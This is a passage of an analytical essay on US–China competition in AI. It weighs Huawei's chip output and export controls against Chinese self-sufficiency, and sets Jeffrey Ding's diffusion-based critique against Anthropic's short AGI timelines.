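- Power: 299,000 × 700 watts = about 209 megawatts, compared with 100 megawatts for the B200s.

Those are rated speeds, and DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivers only 60% of an H100's performance, rather than the 76% its rating implies. If the B200 keeps its rated advantage over the H100, the company needs about 379,000 chips and 265 megawatts. Cooling and networking would add to the power needed on both sides.

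China can easily spare the extra 109 to 165 megawatts. According to Chan, it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, over three thousand times as much. The problem is chip supply, because this one cluster would take 37% to 47% of the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made that year. Matching a cluster of 100,000 B300s at 4-bit arithmetic would take 675,000 Ascend 950s, or nearly two-thirds of the 950s in the estimate for 2026.

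Huawei has installed enough hardware for one such cluster, but it is spread across many customers. The company says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems of linked 910Cs, and Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* reports that these went to more than 370 customers. If each system has 384 chips, the total is about 384,000 chips, but the average customer has fewer than three systems.

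DeepSeek's plans would concentrate chips much more. According to Inc. Russia, the company wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. These would equal about 80,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, four times the stock that Liang Wenfeng reportedly described to investors. They would take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so delivery will probably run into 2027.

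Huawei's next systems are much larger. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips, and Huawei says clusters of 100,000 will soon be possible. But Nvidia lets all 72 chips in a rack exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods in the whole system. Data traveling between distant chips passes through shared links, which may be congested. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on such systems, but notes that Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to judge them.

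### Software, and the claim about GLM-5

Developers need software to divide a training run among thousands of chips. Nvidia's is called CUDA and Huawei's is called CANN. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that developers complained that CANN was unstable and badly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

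CANN, Huawei's chip software, could improve quickly. Chinese labs are short of compute, so they have good reason to get the most out of Huawei's chips, and the problems they find help Huawei fix the software. Huawei also changed the 950's design so that programmers can use it more like an Nvidia chip. But according to Inc. Russia, leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run finished models.

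GLM-5, a predecessor of the delayed GLM-5.5, might be an exception, since some people claim that Zhipu trained it only on Huawei chips. The number of chips is no obstacle. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which 10,000 of Huawei's 910Cs could perform in about three weeks at 30% of their rated speed. Another Chinese company, iFlytek, had reportedly already trained a language model entirely on domestic hardware in January 2024.

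There are still reasons to doubt the claim. One of Reuters' sources thought the American limits on rented compute could delay GLM-5.5 by months, which would be odd if Zhipu could train its flagship models on Huawei chips alone. The claim might also be true only of the main training run, if Zhipu used Nvidia chips for the experiments before it or the refinement after it. Outsiders can't tell without the company's training records.

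If the claim is fully true, it shows that Huawei's systems and software can handle a large training run, which DeepSeek's failure had put in doubt. It would not show that China can make enough chips for many such runs, or for a much bigger one. The training may also have depended on foreign components, since a cluster of 910Cs probably contains Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

### Four per cent, then two

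Estimates of Huawei's total output combine all these limits. The most quoted ones come from McGuire, who calculated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. People often leave out that this was his generous case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. He considered half as many chips more likely, which would lower Huawei's share of Nvidia's output to less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

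Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips falls between McGuire's two cases. It treats those chips as equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips as equivalent to 23 million. That makes Huawei's output 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. The Institute for Progress's figure of 1–2%, which Feith cited to Congress, is lower partly because it compares Huawei with all American production.

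Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had to use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That estimate leaves out the 950PR, which needs no HBM and probably has Chinese memory. Adding the 750,000 950PRs to the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM gives the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2026, or just over 2% of Nvidia's output. Including the 950PR is fairer to China, though that chip is suitable for fewer kinds of work.

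Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for training them. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers over three times as much arithmetic performance per dollar. If Epoch AI's price for the 950DT predates a 60% price rise, the B300 would also offer more bandwidth per dollar.

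Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, including Cambricon, which aims to produce 500,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's output of AI compute, while Chan cites figures from the market researcher IDC that put Huawei's share of domestic chipmakers' 2025 sales at about half. Depending on the share used, China as a whole makes 5% to 8% as much AI compute as Nvidia.

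Chinese chipmakers look much stronger when measured by market share. They had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, by IDC's count, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection of 50% for 2026. Morgan Stanley expects 86% by 2030. But Washington keeps Nvidia's best chips out of that market and Beijing has turned away most of the H200s, so Chinese companies would gain share even if their output barely grew.

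On this evidence, the AI Futures Project was right that Chinese factories would not produce enough chips to change the balance of compute by 2027. Critics can point to progress at every step from lithography to networking, but American companies and their suppliers have advanced faster.

### Whether the controls speed China up

China was supporting its chip industry long before the US imposed export controls. Chan traces the effort to the founding of Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000. In 2014 the government announced plans to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030, and its 2017 national AI plan listed hardware as a weak point.

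Triolo accepts that China had ambitions but rejects the view that it had always pursued self-reliance in chips. Chinese factories had to compete with foreign ones, so they bought the best foreign tools rather than inferior domestic ones. He writes that before October 2022, Chinese engineers and executives would have thought replacing the whole supply chain undesirable and impractical.

This is a plausible account of how the controls could have done what subsidies could not. Subsidies gave Chinese toolmakers money, but their tools could improve only if factories used them in production and reported what went wrong. Factories had to do this once they could no longer count on foreign suppliers. The clearest examples are the memory makers YMTC, which has worked without American tools since 2022, and CXMT, which has done so since January 2025. Triolo describes CXMT as a key incubator for Chinese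 equipment companies, and he expects that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to operate with half its tools made in China.

Huawei's rotating chairman agrees, saying in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry* that China would not have attempted this if the United States hadn't forced it to. Huawei has an interest in saying so because it would like Washington to think the controls backfire. CSIS, a more neutral source, reports that Chinese buyers of older and simpler chips are switching to domestic suppliers, partly as a hedge against future controls.

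But China can make faster progress in toolmaking and still have fewer AI chips. Without the controls, TSMC could have gone on making Huawei's dies, Korean companies could have supplied the memory, and Chinese labs could have bought Nvidia's best chips. China would probably have far more compute today and a weaker equipment industry. The loss seems large, since McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Some of today's loss is Beijing's choice, because it could have accepted more H200s.

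AI Futures Project thinks stricter controls would delay Chinese self-sufficiency, while Triolo thinks the controls have hastened it. Both can be right, because the effect depends on what Washington restricts. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers without depriving their factories of anything. A ban on equipment helps Chinese toolmakers in the same way, but it also deprives chip factories of machines they need now. A ban on the parts inside those machines, which AI Futures Project has in mind, would hurt the toolmakers as well. SMIC still depends on ASML's DUV machines for its advanced chips, so stricter rules on equipment and parts could set back Chinese production by years, even while they strengthened China's determination to become self-sufficient.

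The evidence supports Chan's version of the objection best. The controls have slowed China's AI so far, and have probably brought an independent chip industry closer. Chan doesn't say how many years closer, and without that number nobody can tell whether China will eventually gain more than it has lost.

### After 2030

Triolo and AI Futures Project disagree less about dates than their language suggests. Triolo thinks Chinese equipment will dramatically affect the global industry by the end of the decade, but that complete freedom from American technology is "still quite distant". In The Cairo Review, he expected pressure on Chinese companies to ease gradually as domestic supply grew. AI Futures Project expects America's lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if Washington enforces the controls badly.

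This last forecast may be too generous to China, judging by Epoch AI's numbers. In an optimistic scenario, China's memory makers start two million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be about three or four times all the compute that the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese developers could reach at the end of 2026, but only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. America would therefore still have much more compute than China, unless its own growth had stalled.

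Some people think China could overtake the United States. An AI 2027 co-author later gave it a serious chance of doing so in both compute and AI after 2030, because China might have working EUV machines by then while American data centres ran short of electricity. Epoch AI's projection assumes neither. A power shortage would limit how many Nvidia chips American companies could use, however many Nvidia made.

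Huawei also has a plan that doesn't depend on EUV. Its technique, which it calls LogicFolding, stacks two layers of circuits so that more transistors fit in the same area. Huawei is starting with phone chips in 2026, plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030, and aims to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

Stacking makes the yield problem worse, because both dies have to work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei will need far fewer manufacturing defects, smaller dies, or both. But export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

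## Whether the first years decide the outcome

Chinese factories can't make enough chips to overtake the United States by 2027, but they might come much closer in the 2030s. The American lead in chips therefore matters most if AGI arrives soon and quickly turns into economic and military power. If AGI comes much later, or takes decades to change factories and armies, export controls could hurt the United States and bring it little benefit.

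Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an August 2025 post, suggests that American chip policy rested mainly on the idea of an AI that can improve itself. A country that had one would keep pulling ahead, so it could accept losing other kinds of leverage over China. Without self-improvement, a lead of a year or two looks more like an ordinary commercial advantage, which competitors erode.

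### The two-year window

In his reply to Anthropic in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding attributes seven assumptions to the company:

1. Transformative AI will arrive within two years, so only what governments do before then will decide the competition.
2. It will spread through economies and armies almost immediately.
3. If Chinese models are about as good as American ones, China will win on adoption.
4. There are only two possible futures, one with democratic AI under American leadership and one with authoritarian AI.
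5. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, the Communist Party would have had access to it first.
6. Chinese labs depend on distilling American models.
7. A close race discourages responsible development.

Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has heard throughout that AGI is two years away. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028. The end of Amodei's forecast period was about 35 months away when he made the forecast. Sixteen months later, the end of Anthropic's was still about 31 months away.

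That is a fair criticism of the deadline, but a delay of a year or two wouldn't weaken the argument about chips much. If AGI arrived in 2029 instead of 2027, Chinese factories would still be far behind. Ding's case depends on a longer delay, and he thinks AI might not affect national power for ten years or more. By then, partly because of the controls, China could have its own advanced chip industry and a supply chain that Washington can no longer restrict.

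### From a new model to national power

Anthropic wrote that a government with a new AI capability in targeting, hacking or drone swarms could field it "in weeks, not years". Ding objects based on the history of general-purpose technologies, which keep improving for a long time and find uses in most industries. He studied more than ten of them for his book and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armed forces gradually and mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He thinks Anthropic pays too much attention to eye-catching weapons such as drone swarms, and that enthusiasts have exaggerated AI's role in the drones used in Ukraine.

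The book also argues that the country that invents a technology often gains less than the country that spreads it through its own economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, yet computers spread faster through the American economy. Ding attributes these outcomes largely to whether countries had trained many ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to local needs. A few brilliant scientists could not make up for a shortage of such engineers.

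Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, find much of this history persuasive but question its use for policy. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University points out that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He also thinks that if power shifts begin decades before anyone can see them, even far-sighted politicians have little reason to act on the theory.

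Ding's evidence on AI itself comes from OpenAI. Three of its engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, but for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's output. Their job became designing the AI agents' working environment, specifying incentives and building feedback loops. Ding argues that if three specialists at a leading AI company had to reorganise their work this much, an entire economy or army will take a long time to do the same.

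Anthropic gives an example of much faster change. With access to Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. They were working on software they already knew how to fix, so they didn't need new machinery, laws or training programmes. The speed of adoption seems to depend heavily on the task. A hacking unit could probably use a better model within weeks, but a navy that wanted AI to run its shipyards would have to change much more.

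Ding (2023) made a similar distinction in his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He said that his argument was most relevant to economic growth and less relevant to military power, where it can make sense to put innovation first. He added that even an army that is first to field a new system may be slow to spread it through its units. His historical work is therefore better evidence against a sudden economic takeover than against a sudden advantage in cyberattacks.

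### Whether China adopts faster

Anthropic fears that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster, but Ding thinks China is worse at adoption than the United States. Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that assessments of national power give too much weight to new inventions and too little to their spread. A country has a diffusion deficit if it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through the economy.

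The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) uses the Soviet Union as a precedent. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. In a comparison of countries across nine technologies, it ranked first in pioneering innovations and last in adopting them. American officials who counted scientists and satellites therefore overestimated how long the Soviet Union could keep rising.

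The table gives Ding's main evidence that China has the same problem. He calculated the two averages by dividing the indicators in the Global Innovation Index into those about producing new technology and those about spreading it.

| Measure | Date of data | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank, producing new technology | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank, spreading technology | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
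| World rank, access to and use of digital technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Companies' cloud adoption rate | 2018 | Less than half the American rate | Over 85% |
| Universities able to train AI engineers | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

A university meets the standard if it employs even one researcher who has published one paper at a leading AI conference. Cloud computing matters because most companies would use AI through it.

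All the data in the table are older than ChatGPT. Schaefer's more recent cloud figures also put China at about half the American level, so this part of the deficit seems to have lasted. But Ding has underestimated China before. In 2023 he told the Senate that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months", while on Epoch AI's measure the lag was never more than 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025. That mistake was about making models, which Ding considers China's stronger side, so it doesn't refute his view of adoption, but it is a reason to look for newer evidence.

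Alvin Graylin provides the newest figure on China's side. Grace and Graylin's *Virtual Fireside* reports that Chinese users and companies were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, a thousand times as many as two years earlier. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. That is about 100,000 tokens a day for every person in China, far more than people could read, so software must be processing many of them automatically. Use on this scale seems inconsistent with the idea that China is slow to use AI at all. However, a few large internet companies could account for most of the tokens, and Ding's argument is about how widely AI spreads among ordinary businesses.

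In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, the Stanford economists Guo and Xu (2026) reach Ding's conclusion for a different reason. They think China lacks demand. High American wages give companies a reason to automate, while China has weak consumption, high unemployment and falling prices, none of which automation would fix. They also claim that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. This overstates the history, since few people in Britain could vote when the first one began there, but their argument about demand doesn't depend on it.

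David Kang of the University of Southern California objects that China may not need to be as efficient as the United States. China has four times as many people, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also uses up resources. By his figures, China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, while Japan's reached 71% in the 1990s and still fell back.

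China seems to adopt consumer technology quickly, but ordinary businesses there seem to adopt technology more slowly. Ding accepts that China was quick to adopt mobile payments and high-speed rail. If he is right that the rest of the economy is slower, the United States would keep an advantage even if both countries had equally good models, and losing some of its chip lead would hurt it less than Anthropic fears.

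### Ding's other objections

Ding has less to say about the last four assumptions, and his replies vary in strength. He thinks the choice between two futures repeats an old mistake about the internet, which many people expected to spread democracy. Anthropic presents its two scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, but its recommendations don't allow for much between them. Ding also doubts that the world will divide into purely American and purely Chinese AI. For example, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

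Ding concedes that Anthropic has a point about the Communist Party's access to a Chinese Mythos. China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities to the government, though a study he cites found it unclear whom they cover. He is also not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. His reply on distillation deals more with Anthropic's standing to complain and the side effects of a ban than with the evidence.

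Ding's reply on safety uses a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. They found that when teams keep their capabilities private, adding more teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability and less dangerous at high ones. Anthropic's claim is about the distance between teams, not their number, so the passage Ding quotes doesn't directly contradict it. Ding makes a stronger practical point that tighter chip controls make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on safety, and he thinks Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

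### Several contests

Kyle Chan thinks Chinese companies are competing on other measures altogether. His Brookings article on China's "multiple AI races" names three:

- Efficiency: Chinese labs try to get more from each chip, for instance by storing a model's numbers with less precision, which can halve the memory it needs.
- Adoption: they give models away and sell services around them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models.
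- Physical AI: they put AI into cars, phones and robots. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates apps by itself, and several companies want to make humanoid robots by the thousand.

Chan contrasts this with American spending on AI computing infrastructure, which he expects to pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. He worries that the spending could turn the American economy into a giant bet on AGI.

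Graylin distinguishes four contests: raw capability, military power, innovation and platform adoption. He thinks Washington competes mostly in the first two and Beijing mostly in the last two, so each misreads the other. He considers only the military contest zero-sum and thinks both countries would do better by cooperating in the other three.

Anthropic partly agrees, since domestic adoption is one of its own four fronts, but it thinks model quality matters most because better models also drive adoption and exports. Whether that is true depends on how fast AI improves. If AI in 2028 can do the work of top engineers, it could help its owner catch up in robotics and everything else. If models improve slowly and stay close in quality, companies will choose among them by price and convenience, and Chan's contests will matter more than which country has the best model.

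### Eric Schmidt's change of emphasis

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued on both sides. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) said that AI researchers now anticipated superintelligence, and treated AI chips as a currency of power. Programmable Mutter quotes a Wall Street Journal article, published under Schmidt's name the same year, that promoted AGI and predicted that AI as capable as the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade.

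On 19 August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu published a New York Times essay titled "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." According to the extracts in New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025), they said it was uncertain when AGI would arrive and warned that America could fall behind China, which was busy using existing AI. They described Chinese companies putting AI into hospitals, cars and home appliances, and village farmers competing to improve AI tools for the harvest. They also cited an academic AI society's survey of 475 people, more than three-quarters of whom thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough.

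Schmidt had become less confident about the date and more worried about adoption, but he hadn't reversed his position. The March paper had already called adoption a determining factor in national strength. It also opposed a government crash programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project (Fortune, 2025). In December, Schmidt's *How the U.S. Can Lead* (2025) described "multiple overlapping contests" but still said that AGI could shift the global balance of power.

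### If AI speeds up AI research

The best reply to Ding's historical argument is that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development and spread. Ding allows for this in one sentence, and a commenter on his post complained that he otherwise dismissed the possibility. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, also ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own diffusion by copying itself. People had to redesign factories to make use of electric motors, but an AI as good as a skilled engineer might be able to do the equivalent work itself.

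The scenarios also require much less diffusion at first than Ding's history covers. An intelligence explosion requires one AI company to use its own models well, and that company has the money, staff and motive to reorganise around them. Slow adoption by hospitals or small manufacturers wouldn't prevent the explosion and would only delay the next step, in which the company or its government uses the resulting AI to gain power over other countries.

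Epoch AI's index provides a rough test of whether AI-led research has already sped up progress, and it shows no sustained doubling. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with the usual 14. If AI had doubled the speed of progress throughout that period, the score would have reached about 180.

It also shows no plateau. In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued for selling more chips to China on the grounds that progress had stalled. Seven months later, the evidence was against that claim.

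The AI Futures Project's model helps explain why AI could do much of a lab's work without doubling its research speed. The model implies that, if compute stays the same, research speed rises with roughly the 0.47th power of the number of researchers. To double its speed, a lab would need the equivalent of 4.4 times its existing research staff (4.4^0.47 = 2), so AI would have to add the equivalent of about 3.4 times that staff. But once AI can work without supervision, a lab could add thousands of researchers by running copies, and its speed could jump within months. Steady progress in 2026 is therefore compatible with an explosion in 2027 or 2028, though it gives no reason to expect one.

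The AI Futures Project had forecast that 2027 and 2028 would be the crucial years, but its own grading suggests a later period. The group measured progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's speed. If that pace continued, the crucial period would run from about December 2027 to the start of 2031, counting from publication in April 2025. This adjustment is crude because the group expects progress to speed up, but it moves the end of the period close to the years in which the group thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips.

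### Energy and the 2030s

The AI Futures Project concedes that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favour China on both energy and chips. The two sides therefore agree on more than the tone of Ding's essay suggests.

China's advantage in electricity is large. In July 2025 Schmidt said that electricity, rather than chips, was AI's natural limit and that the United States would need another 92 gigawatts (Smith 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*). At its 2025 pace, China adds that much generating capacity in about two months. Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum, so the comparison overstates China's advantage. But even a fraction of that capacity could power many data centres.

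The AI Futures Project doesn't expect China's spare power to matter by 2028, because it thinks China will have too few chips to use it and the United States can find enough power for its own chips until then. Energy would become a major Chinese advantage if the chip shortage eased, or if American power shortages left chips idle. Both changes are more likely in the 2030s, so a late AGI would help China in two ways.

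### Early or late, strict or loose

The table combines the timing of AGI with the strictness of American controls. The AI Futures Project made the forecasts about the size of the lead.

| | Strict controls | Loose controls |
|---|---|---|
| AGI around 2027–28 | The United States has a strong lead when it matters most. The controls' long-term costs hardly count. | The United States has a slight lead, with China three to six months behind if it pools its chips. |
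| AGI in the 2030s | The lead could last until 2035 or beyond, with Chinese chip independence delayed to the late 2030s. Ding warns that controls may instead speed up that independence. | The lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, and China has its own chips and more electricity. Adoption matters more. |

In the top row, chips matter most. The AI Futures Project thinks a few hundred million dollars for better enforcement could decide the contest, and that the US government would rank this above national defence if it understood the stakes. Ding doesn't seem to dispute this reasoning, but he does dispute how likely the top row's scenario is.

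The bottom left cell contains a disagreement about the facts. The AI Futures Project considers strict controls useful even if AGI comes in 2033, because China still wouldn't have caught up. On that view, the two-year deadline is unnecessary, and what matters is whether AGI arrives before China can do without American technology. Ding's warning applies if restrictions help China reach that point sooner. Restrictions on finished chips seem more likely to do so than restrictions on the parts that Chinese toolmakers need. The bottom right cell may be too favourable to China, since Epoch AI's projections leave Huawei far behind Nvidia even in 2030.

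Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, framed the choice in almost the same way in a January 2026 article with Tal Feldman. According to Brookings, they asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for an extended period, and argued for much tighter controls in the first case. A government has to choose before it knows the answer. Suppose the chance of an early AGI is *p*, controls bring a benefit *B* if it comes early, and they have a net cost *C* if it comes late. Controls are then worth having if

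*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If the benefit is four times the cost, *p* has to be above 20%, and if the two are equal, above 50%. Anthropic could therefore drop its confident date for transformative AI and still defend the controls if it showed that early AGI was reasonably likely and that being first would bring a large, lasting advantage. Ding's criticism of the company's certainty doesn't apply to this weaker argument, but his evidence on slow diffusion does, because it lowers the estimate of *B*.

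Waiting for better evidence has drawbacks whether Washington allows chip sales or restricts them, because the government can't later recall chips that Chinese companies have bought or dismantle a Chinese chip industry that its controls helped to create.
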